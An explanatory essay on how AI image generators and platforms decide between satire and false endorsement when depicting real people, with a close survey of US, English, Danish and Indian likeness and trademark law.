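# Satire and False Endorsement: How Image Generators Handle Pictures of Real People

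## The decision an image generator has to make

An image generator is a program that makes a new picture from a written request, sometimes together with an uploaded photograph. Companies that offer these programs, such as OpenAI, Google and Midjourney, are called providers. Some requests name real people, so each provider needs a rule about whom its generator may draw and what it may show them doing. Software has to apply that rule almost every time because there are so many requests. OpenAI says its image tools produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, The Next Web reported in September 2026.

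Suppose someone asks for a photograph of a well-known film actor in a kitchen, smiling and holding up a can of Vantle, an energy drink invented for this example. The generator returns an image that looks professionally shot. The actor has never tasted Vantle and knows nothing about the picture.

If a comedian posts the picture with the mock slogan "Vantle. Tastes like a signed contract," it is satire about film stars who are paid to promote drinks, and few people would read it as the actor's own recommendation. If a fraudster runs the same picture as a paid post, with the words "I start every day with Vantle" and a link to a shop that collects card numbers, it is a fraudulent advertisement. If a third person posts it without any text, some viewers will assume it comes from a real campaign, some will think a photographer caught the actor at breakfast, and a few will look for the joke. They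 can't tell from the image alone which reading is right.

In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators and visual deception, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) write that this depends on the role someone claims for a picture. The same scene can be presented as an illustration in one place and as proof of an event in another, and the stakes change with the role.

Something close to the Vantle case happened in August 2024. DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024) traced a set of AI-made pictures to two accounts on X. One picture showed the singer Taylor Swift as Uncle Sam, with a headline asking people to vote for Donald Trump; others showed women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. The next day Trump posted screenshots of them on Truth Social, along with two real photographs of a supporter in such a T-shirt, and added "I accept!" Swift had endorsed nobody at that point. One of the original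 posts carried a satire label. CBS News' *Trump shares fake "Swifties for Trump" images* (2024) reported that its creator had told reporters the label was clear and Trump had got the joke. ABC News' *Trump's post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement is his latest embrace* (2024) noted that the label was still there in the screenshot, though small, and that Trump did not make clear whether his post was in jest. His repost, without any change to the picture, had turned a joke into something that at least resembled an accepted endorsement.

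A provider has to define in writing what counts as violating someone's rights and what is essentially political cartooning. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, commenting on the case in the Berkman Klein Center's *Deliberately designed to deceive* (2024), said that people have a general idea of what they dislike, but that this distinction is very hard to define.

### The terms

A *likeness* is anything that identifies a particular person, especially the face, but also the voice, the name or a distinctive manner. It need not include the face. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) recounts a lawsuit against the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put the plaintiff's back tattoos on a model whose face did not show. The paper's own definition covers only visual depictions. A *public figure* is a person widely known through office, fame or a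 public role, such as the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário. Laws and company policies define the term differently, which matters most for people who are famous only locally or briefly.

Today's generators can achieve *photorealism*, the quality of looking like something a camera recorded, even for faces that viewers know well. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 115 people saw pictures of 100 celebrities, most of them Hollywood actors. Half the pictures were real photographs and half came from ChatGPT. Participants were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing, and spotted only about a third of the AI pictures. Knowing a face well made them better at recognizing real photographs but not at catching fakes, and may have made them slightly worse at the latter. The researchers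 cropped the pictures to the head and neck and matched the AI pictures' brightness and blur to the real photographs, so a full kitchen scene with a hand around a can would have given viewers more places to look for errors. Generators have also improved since. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its September 2026 release, warns that the model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of real people or events.

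*Parody* imitates a person or work to comment on that person or work. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) gives the example of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, whose AI-made posts in 2025 mocked Trump's style on social media. *Satire* is broader. It ridicules people, institutions or society, and it may use a person's likeness to comment on something else. The comedian's Vantle post uses an actor's face to mock celebrity advertising, so it is satire but not parody of the actor, a distinction that matters to some courts.

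A *false endorsement* is a false suggestion that a person sponsors or approves of a product, candidate or cause, regardless of which legal tests apply. In September 2024, for example, a Facebook user posted a video in which an AI version of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário urged people to download a gambling game called Plinko. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled on the post in *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025).

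The last two terms concern disclosure. A *label* is a visible notice that a picture is AI-made, altered or satirical, such as Meta's "AI info" tag. *Provenance data* are machine-readable information about where a file came from. OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata, a signed record attached to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark in the pixels. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), a voluntary industry framework, calls labels direct disclosure and provenance data indirect disclosure.

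Neither kind of provenance data can show whether an endorsement is genuine. In October 2025 Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, released a campaign advertisement in which an AI-made Cuomo drove a subway train and washed the windows of a skyscraper. Cuomo approved of the advertisement even though it was artificial. Likewise, a perfect record of origin for the Vantle picture would show that a generator made it, but not whether the actor had agreed.

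### What the provider can see and what the platform can see

OpenAI's system card describes three checks. A language model first screens the written request and refuses it if it breaks the rules. If the request passes, a second model examines the text along with any uploaded pictures to assess what the user seems to want. The second model then inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

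The Vantle request would look the same at each of those points whether it came from the comedian, the fraudster or an advertising agency preparing a pitch to the actor. Adding "for a satire page" would not distinguish them, because the fraudster can type those words too. The provider can more easily tell what the picture means when the joke is inside it, for instance when the can carries the slogan about the contract. In most cases, though, the meaning will depend on accompanying text that has not been written yet.

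Bariach and colleagues separate harm that anyone can see in a picture from harm that depends on context. Their example of the second kind is a fake photograph of Trump's arrest, which could do political damage because viewers knew of the real criminal case. They expect the generator's filters to have trouble with such pictures and propose that the provider watermark them. The platform could then tell viewers that the pictures are synthetic and judge the context. They also suggest that image-reading models could describe each picture for the provider's filter. That might catch a familiar news event, but the filter would still lack any caption written after the picture is made.

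A platform, such as Instagram, TikTok or X, is a service where people post and share finished pictures. The company that runs it can see the caption, the account's history, the link, the payment if the post is an advertisement, and users' reactions. In the Ronaldo case, the link led to a different game from the one in the video, and more than 50 users reported the post, which had over 600,000 views. Meta still left it up until the Oversight Board took the case.

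Meta explained that only its specialist teams could remove a post for impersonating a celebrity, because someone had to confirm that the celebrity had not endorsed the product. That reasoning applies to platforms in general. The Board accepted that some posts need such expertise but held that ordinary reviewers could handle others, including this one, in which the voice was out of sync with the lips. The Board's argument seems right for crude fakes, but it helps less with a clean photograph of an actor with a can, where a reviewer would need to know whether an endorsement contract exists.

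Unlike the provider, the platform also can't be certain where a picture came from. Meta told the Board that the Ronaldo video carried none of the industry's standard markers of AI origin and that the user had not disclosed that it was made with AI. Provenance data are supposed to pass this information from the provider to the platform, but Wu and colleagues point out that converting a file or taking a screenshot can remove the data. Trump's Swift post consisted of screenshots. Some generators are also free to download and run on the user's own computer, where no provider checks anything.

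The same company can run both an image generator and the platform where its pictures are posted. Meta offers a generator and runs Facebook and Instagram, and xAI's generator, Grok, works inside X. This makes it easier to follow a picture after it is generated, but it doesn't help when the user requests the picture, because there is no post to read yet.

The provider has to guess how a picture will be used from evidence that mostly concerns its content, because it cannot take the picture back once the user has it, and platforms can take a long time to act, as the Ronaldo case shows. Bariach and colleagues lean some way towards leaving the matter to platforms, since most of the harm comes with distribution and a misleading picture of a politician that stays on the user's own machine may harm nobody. Sexual imagery, which can do harm just by being made, and pictures of private individuals fall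 under stricter rules and are not covered here.

### Two ways to be wrong

The provider can let a deceptive picture through, or it can refuse a legitimate joke. Different people pay for the two mistakes.

When the generator produces a deceptive picture, the actor loses control over what their face is used to sell, and their reputation may suffer. The actor may also have to deny the endorsement, and Bariach and colleagues report that the philosophers Rini and Cohen argue that forcing someone to deny a fabrication is itself a harm. People who believe the advertisement lose money. If the endorsement is political, voters get a false idea of who supports whom.

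A false refusal, in which the provider refuses a legitimate request, deprives the comedian of the picture and the audience of the joke. That loss is harder to dismiss when the target is a head of government than when it is an energy drink. shirin anlen and Kat Cizek, who write about AI and documentary film, call satire a pressure valve of democracy. Their essay *How Sora 2 Mainstreams the Collapse Between Irony and Information* repeats an earlier warning that automated moderation can remove satire without understanding its context or intent. The essay is also critical of the technology, arguing that satire needs an audience that already knows what is real and that realistic AI video is eroding that shared knowledge.

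The second mistake is also much harder to notice. A fake endorsement that spreads will reach the newspapers, and perhaps a court, while a comedian who is refused an image just does something else. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, made this point when the company loosened its rules in March 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Jang wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest because nobody counts the good uses that never happen. Jang was defending an employer's decision that made the product more attractive, but the observation still holds.

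Let *p* be the share of requests like the Vantle one that lead to deception, *D* the average harm from a deceptive picture, and *J* the average loss from refusing an honest user. If a refusal always prevents the deception, refusing all such requests does less damage than granting them when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*J*, or equivalently when *p* > *J*/(*D* + *J*). If a deception is 20 times as bad as a lost joke, the provider should refuse once more than one request in 21 is deceptive. If half of the refused fraudsters get their picture from another generator, refusal prevents only half of the harm while honest users lose as much as before, so the threshold rises to one in 11.

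Nobody can estimate these numbers with any confidence. Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting cannot measure how often people misuse the current generators, and people disagree about how much a joke is worth. A provider can make the choice less stark by drawing the actor as a cartoon or visibly labeling the picture, though either may spoil the joke. How well these measures protect viewers is an empirical question.

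Because so much is left to judgment, providers have adopted very different rules. In October 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest, and CJR published the results. Grok allowed all fifteen, Meta's generator refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Sora, a video app that OpenAI has since closed, would show only people who had opted in, so OpenAI was applying different rules to the same people in ChatGPT and Sora that month.

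## When a false endorsement is unlawful

In the United States, the actor in the Vantle picture could sue on two grounds. State law gives people a *right of publicity*, the right to control the commercial use of their identity. Federal trademark law, in section 43(a)(1)(A) of the Lanham Act, forbids misleading people about who sponsors or approves of a product. The fraudster with the invented quotation would very likely lose on both. But a company that runs the same picture with a large notice that the actor has nothing to do with the drink may be safe under the Lanham Act and still owe the actor money under state law.

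### The right of publicity

California's version matters most in practice because so many famous people live there. The current text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, makes a person liable for knowingly using someone's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products, or to advertise or sell something, without prior consent.

California also has an older, judge-made right that exists alongside the statute. The federal appeals court for the western states set the two side by side in the Ninth Circuit's *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001). Under the common law, the plaintiff must prove four things:

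1. The defendant used the plaintiff's identity.
2. The defendant appropriated the plaintiff's name or likeness to its own advantage, "commercially or otherwise."
3. The plaintiff did not consent.
4. The plaintiff suffered an injury as a result.

A plaintiff who relies on section 3344 must prove all of that and also that the use was knowing and directly connected to a commercial purpose, but the remedies are better. A winning plaintiff receives $750 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. To establish those profits, the plaintiff only has to show gross revenue, and the defendant must then prove its expenses. Punitive damages are possible. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, so an actor who brings a weak claim risks a large bill. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 683* (2025) has normally given a defendant two business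 days to comply with a court order under the section to take a picture down.

Section 3344 requires no consent for uses in connection with a political campaign. Taylor Swift would therefore have had trouble using it against the "Swifties for Trump" pictures. The common law has no such list of exclusions. In 2009 a federal judge in California let the singer Jackson Browne pursue a publicity claim and a Lanham Act claim over an advertisement for John McCain's presidential campaign that used one of Browne's songs. The law on false political endorsements is less certain than the law on false product endorsements, but they aren't automatically lawful.

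New York protects this right only by statute. In 1902 its highest court refused to recognize a common-law right in a case about a flour company that had printed a young woman's portrait on its posters, and the legislature responded with a statute the next year. Sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. A user can be liable without knowing that consent was missing, although knowledge can increase the damages. In 1984 a New York judge applied the statute to a Christian Dior advertisement that featured a double of Jacqueline Onassis, and held that a photograph of the double could count as a "portrait or picture" of Onassis. An AI picture of the actor is in much the same position, because the audience recognizes the actor even though nobody took a photograph.

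Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security. The act protects a person's name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice. It also applies to anyone who publishes or distributes a person's voice or likeness knowing that the person did not authorize it, so liability can extend beyond advertisements. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), one section protects the interests of music labels that have contracts with recording artists.

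Heirs can also have rights in a dead person's identity. California added a statute protecting those rights in 1984. In a 2001 case about drawings of the Three Stooges, the California Supreme Court described it as evidently modeled on section 3344. The protection now lasts for 70 years after death. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws, notes that California revised the statute in 2025 to address digital replicas. The amendments cover AI-made performances by dead people in films and recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. New York's protection lasts for 40 years after death and covers people who were living in the state when they died. Tennessee protects everyone for 10 years after death and then for as long as someone keeps exploiting the identity commercially. A provider whose advertising rule covers only living people therefore overlooks a fair number of potential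 plaintiffs.

People also can't avoid these laws by working from a state with a weaker one. Five of the plaintiffs in *Downing* lived in Hawaii, which had no statute like section 3344, but the court let them use California's because the defendant had distributed its catalog there.

### How much of a person the right covers

A request for a photorealistic picture of the actor's face is easier to judge than a request for a double, a cartoon, or a scene that brings someone to mind without showing them. Courts worked through most of these harder problems decades before image generators existed.

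In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing in a commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of Midler's former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Company* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that section 3344 did not apply, because the voice in the commercial was the backup singer's and "likeness" in the statute means a visual image. But the court allowed Midler's common-law claim. It held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product was unlawful in California because it took part of the singer's identity. The University of Oregon's *J385*, a course page on communication law, gives the eventual award as $400,000.

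The singer Tom Waits had publicly refused for years to appear in commercials when Frito-Lay's agency, Tracy-Locke, hired a Waits imitator for a Doritos radio advertisement. The agency's lawyer warned of a "high profile" risk of a lawsuit, so the agency also recorded a safer version with another singer, but Frito-Lay chose the imitation. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for misappropriating Waits's voice. The trial judge had told the jury, in effect, that anyone may use a singer's style, and that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe they were hearing him, not merely be reminded of him.

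A week before the *Waits* ruling, the Ninth Circuit had gone further in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), a case about a picture. Samsung had run a series of humorous magazine advertisements that imagined its products still in use in the next century. One showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside the letter board from *Wheel of Fortune*, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, the show's hostess, had not agreed to it. The court held that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, but it let her common-law claim go to a jury because that claim depended on whether Samsung had taken her identity, by whatever means. The majority reasoned that if courts protected only a fixed list of features, a clever advertiser could take someone's identity by using a feature that wasn't on the list.

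Samsung argued that its advertisement was a parody and cited cases about spoof advertisements, including one that mocked the preacher Jerry Falwell. The court rejected this argument because those spoofs were made to mock their targets, whereas Samsung's joke was part of a real advertisement for video recorders. A court would reject the same defense from a company that used a funny picture of the actor to sell Vantle. The constitutional protection for jokes that are not advertisements is a separate matter.

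In 1993 the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, and Judge Alex Kozinski dissented. He argued that the majority had turned a right in one's name and face into a right against being "evoked." Viewers thought of White because of the game board, and would have done so even if a monkey in a wig had stood beside it, so the ruling gave her control over her job as well as her appearance. Kozinski also objected that the new right lacked copyright's limits, such as fair use, and would let actors veto parodies of the shows they appeared in. The joke about a robot replacing White also works only if viewers can see that it is a robot.

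Kozinski's last point seems strong against the false endorsement claim, which depends on whether people would be misled. It is weaker against the publicity claim, which doesn't require anybody to mistake the robot for White. The stronger objection to that claim is that it is vague, because an advertiser can check whether a picture shows someone's face but can't easily check whom it will bring to mind. White won, and a jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994, according to the University of Oregon.

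A provider cannot prevent every actionable picture by blocking famous names. The *White* majority imagined a bald robot in a red number 23 basketball uniform, dunking with its tongue out, and said any sports viewer would recognize Michael Jordan. A user could type that description into an image generator without naming anyone.

Drawing the actor as a cartoon may not solve the problem either. The judges in *White* expressly left open when a caricature becomes a "likeness." Six years later, the same court held that a drawing of an old-time baseball pitcher in a Coors beer advertisement could be a likeness of Don Newcombe because the pitcher's stance made him recognizable, even though the artist had changed the uniform.

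### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

Section 43(a)(1)(A) makes a person liable for using a false or misleading representation in connection with goods or services if it is likely to confuse people about whether someone else is affiliated with them, sponsors them or approves of them. Courts treat a celebrity's identity as something like a trademark, and the celebrity need not compete with the advertiser. In *Waits*, Frito-Lay argued that a singer had no standing to sue because he was not a competitor. The court replied that a purported endorser will rarely be a competitor but is the person best placed to enforce the law. The endorser does need an economic interest in their own identity, so the claim is a poor fit for a private person whose face has no commercial value. Section 3344, by contrast, protects "another," whether or not that person is famous.

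The main question is *likelihood of confusion*, meaning whether an appreciable share of ordinary consumers would probably think that the person had approved the product. The Ninth Circuit assesses this using eight factors, which it developed for disputes between companies with similar trademarks and restated for celebrities in *Downing*.

The clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch bought a 1965 photograph of well-known surfers for $100 and, without asking the surfers, printed it with their names in a surfing-themed catalog. The next two pages offered T-shirts exactly like the ones the surfers were wearing. The table shows the court's treatment of each factor alongside the fraudster's Vantle advertisement.

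| Factor | The surfers in *Downing* | The fraudulent Vantle advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition among the product's intended buyers | A surf historian called them legends, and young buyers plausibly knew them | Favors the actor, who is widely known |
| Relation between the person's fame and the product | Close: surfers and surf clothing | Weak: film acting and an energy drink |
| Similarity of the likeness | An actual photograph, with names | Favors the actor, since the face is photorealistic |
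| Actual confusion | Several people declared that they had believed in the endorsement | Depends on evidence, such as complaints from buyers |
| Marketing channels | Only the catalog | Favors the actor if real endorsements appear in the same feed |
| Care that buyers take | Young buyers of surf clothes are probably not very careful | Probably little, for a cheap drink |
| Intent | A jury could find that Abercrombie meant to suggest endorsement | Strongly favors the actor, given the invented quotation |
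| Likely expansion of the product line | No evidence | Little weight |

The factors do not carry equal weight, and some will not apply. The Ninth Circuit held only that a jury could reasonably find that the catalog had confused people, and it sent the case back for trial, as it had done with White's claim. Many of these disputes go the same way, which gives advertisers a reason to settle.

Abercrombie also argued *nominative fair use*, which allows a company to use someone's name or mark when it needs to refer to that person or their product. For example, a newspaper may name a pop group to run a poll about it. The court rejected this argument because the doctrine covers references to the plaintiff's product, and Abercrombie was selling its own. It also rejected the argument that the owner of a photograph may use the face in it, because copyright in a picture does not extend to the identity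 of the person shown. Provider terms that give the user all rights in a generated picture therefore do not give the user permission to advertise with the actor's face.

Two of the factors, similarity and intent, bear on humor. In *White*, similarity supported both sides, since everything about the scene identified White but the figure was plainly a robot. The judges accepted that Samsung meant to spoof White and *Wheel of Fortune*, but held that it might also have intended to confuse people. Other celebrities in the series had been paid, so readers could reasonably assume that White had been too. Advertisements now often show real celebrities making fun of themselves for money, so a company that says "it was obviously a joke" still has to address the possibility that people thought the celebrity was paid.

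### The two claims applied to the actor and the can

Suppose first that Vantle's manufacturer runs the picture as an advertisement with no notice. The manufacturer knowingly used the actor's likeness to sell a drink without consent, and the actor lost at least the fee for a real endorsement, so the publicity claim is nearly complete. For the Lanham Act claim, the actor still has to persuade a jury that consumers would probably believe the actor endorsed the drink, which should not be hard with a picture this realistic.

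Now the manufacturer adds "AI-generated. This actor does not endorse Vantle" across the picture in large, legible type. If viewers read and believe the disclaimer, the Lanham Act claim becomes much weaker. The publicity claim barely changes, because the manufacturer is still using a famous face to draw attention to its product. In California, a disclaimer does not count as consent. Relying on one is probably the most common legal mistake a well-meaning advertiser could make with an image generator.

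Conversely, trademark law can protect an identity when state law does not. Willamette University's *Court* (2015), a collection of case summaries, describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that upheld a false endorsement verdict over merchandise showing the face of Bob Marley, who died in 1981. As an additional factor, the court considered the fact that the plaintiff was not the celebrity.

The comedian who posts the picture with the slogan about the signed contract is not selling Vantle or anything else, so both claims lack their main element even without the defenses for satire. Selling T-shirts printed with the picture would be riskier, because section 3344 also covers likenesses "on or in products," even when there is no false endorsement.

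The third person, who posts the picture without any text, will mislead some viewers but has probably not violated section 3344 or the Lanham Act, because the post does not sell or advertise anything. The actor could try the common-law claim, which covers advantage "commercially or otherwise," but would need to identify an advantage and an injury.

An advertising agency's mock-up of an actor with a product seems unlikely to cause the injury that a publicity claim requires if the agency shows it only in a private pitch to the actor. In Midler's case, the agency had first sold its client on the idea by playing an edited version of Midler's own recording in a meeting, but the lawsuit was about the commercial that aired. A provider that refuses every picture of a celebrity with a product therefore refuses some requests that the law would tolerate.

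### Who can be liable

The person or company that uses the picture to sell something is the obvious defendant, and hiring someone else to make it offers little protection. Waits won against both Frito-Lay and its agency. The agency had promised to cover Frito-Lay's losses if it was sued, but Frito-Lay was still liable. A user who asks an image generator for a picture and then runs it in an advertisement is in the same position as the advertiser.

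Those who only carry an advertisement have more protection. Section 3344 exempts the owners and employees of advertising media, such as newspapers and television stations, unless they knew that the person had not authorized the use. Online platforms also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields them from most liability for what users post. The law makes an exception for intellectual property claims, but appeals courts disagree about which claims it covers. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual property, so platforms remain shielded from state publicity claims there. The Third Circuit, based in Philadelphia, held in 2021 that a newscaster whose photograph had appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook could bring a state publicity claim against the platform.

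A provider's liability is harder to determine. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that somebody else supplied, but an image generator makes the picture itself, so that protection looks weak. The actor still has to show that one of the claims applies to the provider. The actor could argue that a provider which charges for pictures is selling products with the actor's likeness in them. The provider would answer that it sells a general service, that software handled the request without any employee knowing, and that the user chose both the actor and the can. This answer seems stronger when the user makes those choices. It would be much weaker if the provider advertised its service with sample pictures of the actor.

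Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, a company that sells AI voices, alleging that it had cloned their voices from recordings they made for limited purposes and offered the clones to customers under other names. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed their Lanham Act claims but allowed their claims under sections 50 and 51 to proceed, treating a digital clone as capable of being a person's "voice." The ruling came early in the case and concerned a company that had allegedly picked out two people and sold their voices as products. A general image generator that can draw thousands of celebrities on request does something different, although offering a menu of ready-made celebrity faces would bring it much closer to Lovo.

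Trademark law also has *contributory liability*, under which a supplier can be liable for a customer's violation. Under the Supreme Court's test, from a 1982 case about generic drugs, a supplier is liable if it induced the violation or kept supplying someone it knew, or had reason to know, was committing one. For online services, courts have generally required knowledge of particular violations, not just general awareness that some users break the law. Once the actor's lawyer writes to a provider and identifies the account making the Vantle advertisements, the provider has that knowledge. This legal risk is reason enough for a provider to have a complaints channel that someone reads.

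The ELVIS Act makes a person liable for offering an algorithm, software or service whose primary purpose or function is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. ChatGPT's image tool should fall outside the provision because it mostly makes other things. A small model trained on 200 photographs of one actor and put online for download looks like what the legislators had in mind. A "celebrity selfie" app falls between the two, and its owner has reason to worry about liability.

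Congress has considered a national version, the NO FAKES Act. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and visual likeness, and would prohibit distributing unauthorized replicas or offering a product or service "primarily designed" to create them. In the version introduced in 2025, the ban on tools applied only to replicas of specifically identified people, but it also covered tools with little other commercial use and tools their makers promoted for creating such replicas. Roll Call reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. Platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove replicas could owe up to $750,000 for each unauthorized work. The bill exempts parody, among other things, and lets users contest a removal.

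NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects that such penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material. The fear is reasonable because a platform would face heavy penalties for leaving up a deceptive picture and little consequence for deleting a joke. YouTube and TikTok nevertheless support the bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who had raised concerns in committee, blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Providers should follow the bill's progress, but for now they have to comply with the state laws and the Lanham Act.

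The Federal Trade Commission can act even if the actor does not sue. Its Endorsement Guides require an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, which an invented endorsement cannot do. A separate rule, in force since October 2024, bars businesses from creating or selling celebrity testimonials that misrepresent whether the celebrity used the product, and it carries civil penalties. The agency's 2024 impersonation rule covers people who pose as businesses or government bodies. When the agency issued that rule, it also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals and to companies that supply the means of impersonation when they know, or have reason to know, of the unlawful use. Only the agency can enforce these rules, so the actor would still need one of the claims above to collect money.

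### England, Denmark and India

English law has no general right in one's own image. A celebrity has to sue for *passing off*, a judge-made claim that requires goodwill, a misrepresentation and damage. These requirements make it closer to the Lanham Act than to section 3344.

The leading case involved a picture much like the Vantle one. In 1999 the radio station Talk Radio, later Talksport, promoted itself with a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, which it had altered to replace the mobile phone in his hand with a radio that had the station's name on it. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002) the High Court held that a false endorsement can be passing off if the celebrity has a significant reputation and a "not insignificant" part of the celebrity's market would believe the endorsement was real. The judge awarded Irvine £2,000. The Court of Appeal raised this to £25,000 in 2003 because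 it found that he would not have done the job for less.

In *Fenty v Arcadia* (2015), the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty, sued over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, which the clothing chain Topshop had sold with a license from the photographer but not from her. She won because Topshop had publicized earlier links with her and the photograph resembled publicity for one of her albums, so fans were likely to think she had authorized the shirt. The Court of Appeal repeated that selling a shirt with a star's face on it is not in itself passing off, and one judge thought the case close to the borderline. The Vantle advertisement, which has a clear disclaimer, would probably be found unlawful in California but would have a good chance of being found lawful in England.

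Denmark has taken the opposite approach. In 2025 its government published a draft amendment to the Copyright Act that would forbid publicly sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, during the person's lifetime and for 50 years after death. The draft requires neither a commercial purpose nor confusion, so it would cover even the Vantle picture posted without text. It has an exception for satire. The government planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026. A provider with Danish users should check the enacted text and its starting date before relying on the draft.

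Indian courts have moved faster than either country's legislature, mostly through interim orders, which judges issue before a full trial. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred 16 named defendants, and anyone else who might do the same, from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase for commercial gain, including with AI. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court went further for the singer Arijit Singh, provisionally finding that merely offering an AI tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's, without the celebrity's permission, violates that person's rights. If courts applied that reasoning to faces, a provider could be liable in India for what its generator can draw, before any user has put the picture in an advertisement.

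## What the law protects as parody and satire

The comedian who captions the Vantle picture "Tastes like a signed contract" isn't selling anything, so the two claims in the previous section mostly don't apply. They become relevant again if the comedian sells the joke on T-shirts, and the actor might also sue for libel or emotional distress. American law has no single satire defense that covers all these claims. Courts have developed several protections, most based on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, and a joke protected against one claim can still lose on another.

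### Mockery that nobody takes as fact

In November 1983, *Hustler* magazine ran a mock advertisement for the liqueur Campari. In the real advertisements, celebrities talked about their "first time," meaning their first taste of the drink. *Hustler*'s version had the preacher Jerry Falwell describe drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled it an "ad parody" not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the page as describing actual facts, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

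The Supreme Court overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover for emotional distress over such a caricature without proving that it contained a false statement of fact made with *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Falwell had argued that this caricature was too outrageous to deserve protection. The Court rejected outrageousness as a standard because jurors could judge it only by their own tastes. It also rejected intent to wound as the test, because political cartoonists usually intend to wound their subjects.

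The actual malice requirement in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) limits libel and emotional distress claims, but not necessarily publicity claims. The Court noted in that opinion that it had ruled in 1977 that the requirement does not apply to the right of publicity. Falwell's own likeness claim, brought under a Virginia statute much like New York's section 51, had already failed for a different reason. In *Falwell v. Flynt* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the mock advertisement was not a use "for purposes of trade" because it was not believable and carried a disclaimer.

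The Vantle picture is believable because film stars do promote drinks. Without the comedian's slogan, neither ruling would protect it much, though the actor would also struggle to show that being pictured with an energy drink is damaging enough to be libel.

### Parody and satire in copyright

The rap group 2 Live Crew turned Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" into a crude joke about a less glamorous woman, and Orbison's publisher sued. According to *But It's a Joke*, an article by the law firm Katten, the appeals court ruled against the group because the song was commercial and had taken the heart of the original. The Supreme Court reversed in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), holding that even a commercial parody can be fair use, the copyright defense that permits some unlicensed borrowing.

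The Court distinguished parody from satire. A parodist has to imitate the target, and so has a reason to borrow from it. A satirist who uses a famous song to mock something else has to justify the borrowing, because another song or a new one could have served instead.

The distinction between parody and satire would count against the Vantle joke, because it borrows the actor's face to mock celebrity advertising in general. But courts have mostly not applied that distinction to likenesses. In 2003 the California Supreme Court said that whether a work is parody, satire, caricature or serious commentary does not matter to a right of publicity claim. I think that is the better rule for faces, because a songwriter can mock consumerism with an original tune, but a joke about film stars who sell drinks needs somebody the audience recognizes as a film star.

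The distinction between parody and satire matters again when a user uploads a press photograph or a film still for the generator to alter. The photographer or the studio may have a copyright claim, and a joke aimed at something other than the picture will be harder to defend.

### Expressive works and the right of publicity

Cardtoons, an Oklahoma company, designed trading cards with caricatures of active baseball players and jokes about their salaries and egos. Barry Bonds became "Treasury Bonds." In *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996), a federal appeals court found that the cards violated Oklahoma's publicity statute but held that the First Amendment protected them. The court weighed the players' publicity rights against free speech. It reasoned that players would rarely license cards that ridiculed them, so a right to refuse would mainly let them suppress criticism,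 and that losing the income from such cards would not discourage anyone from playing baseball.

California's courts use a more structured test, from the Three Stooges case *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). The artist Gary Saderup had sold T-shirts and lithographs of his charcoal drawing of the comedians. The California Supreme Court accepted that the drawing was expression and not advertising, but still ruled against him. Under its *transformative-use test*, a court asks whether the likeness is raw material for a new work or the "very sum and substance" of the work. A skillful but conventional portrait fails this test. If the answer is unclear, the court can ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame.

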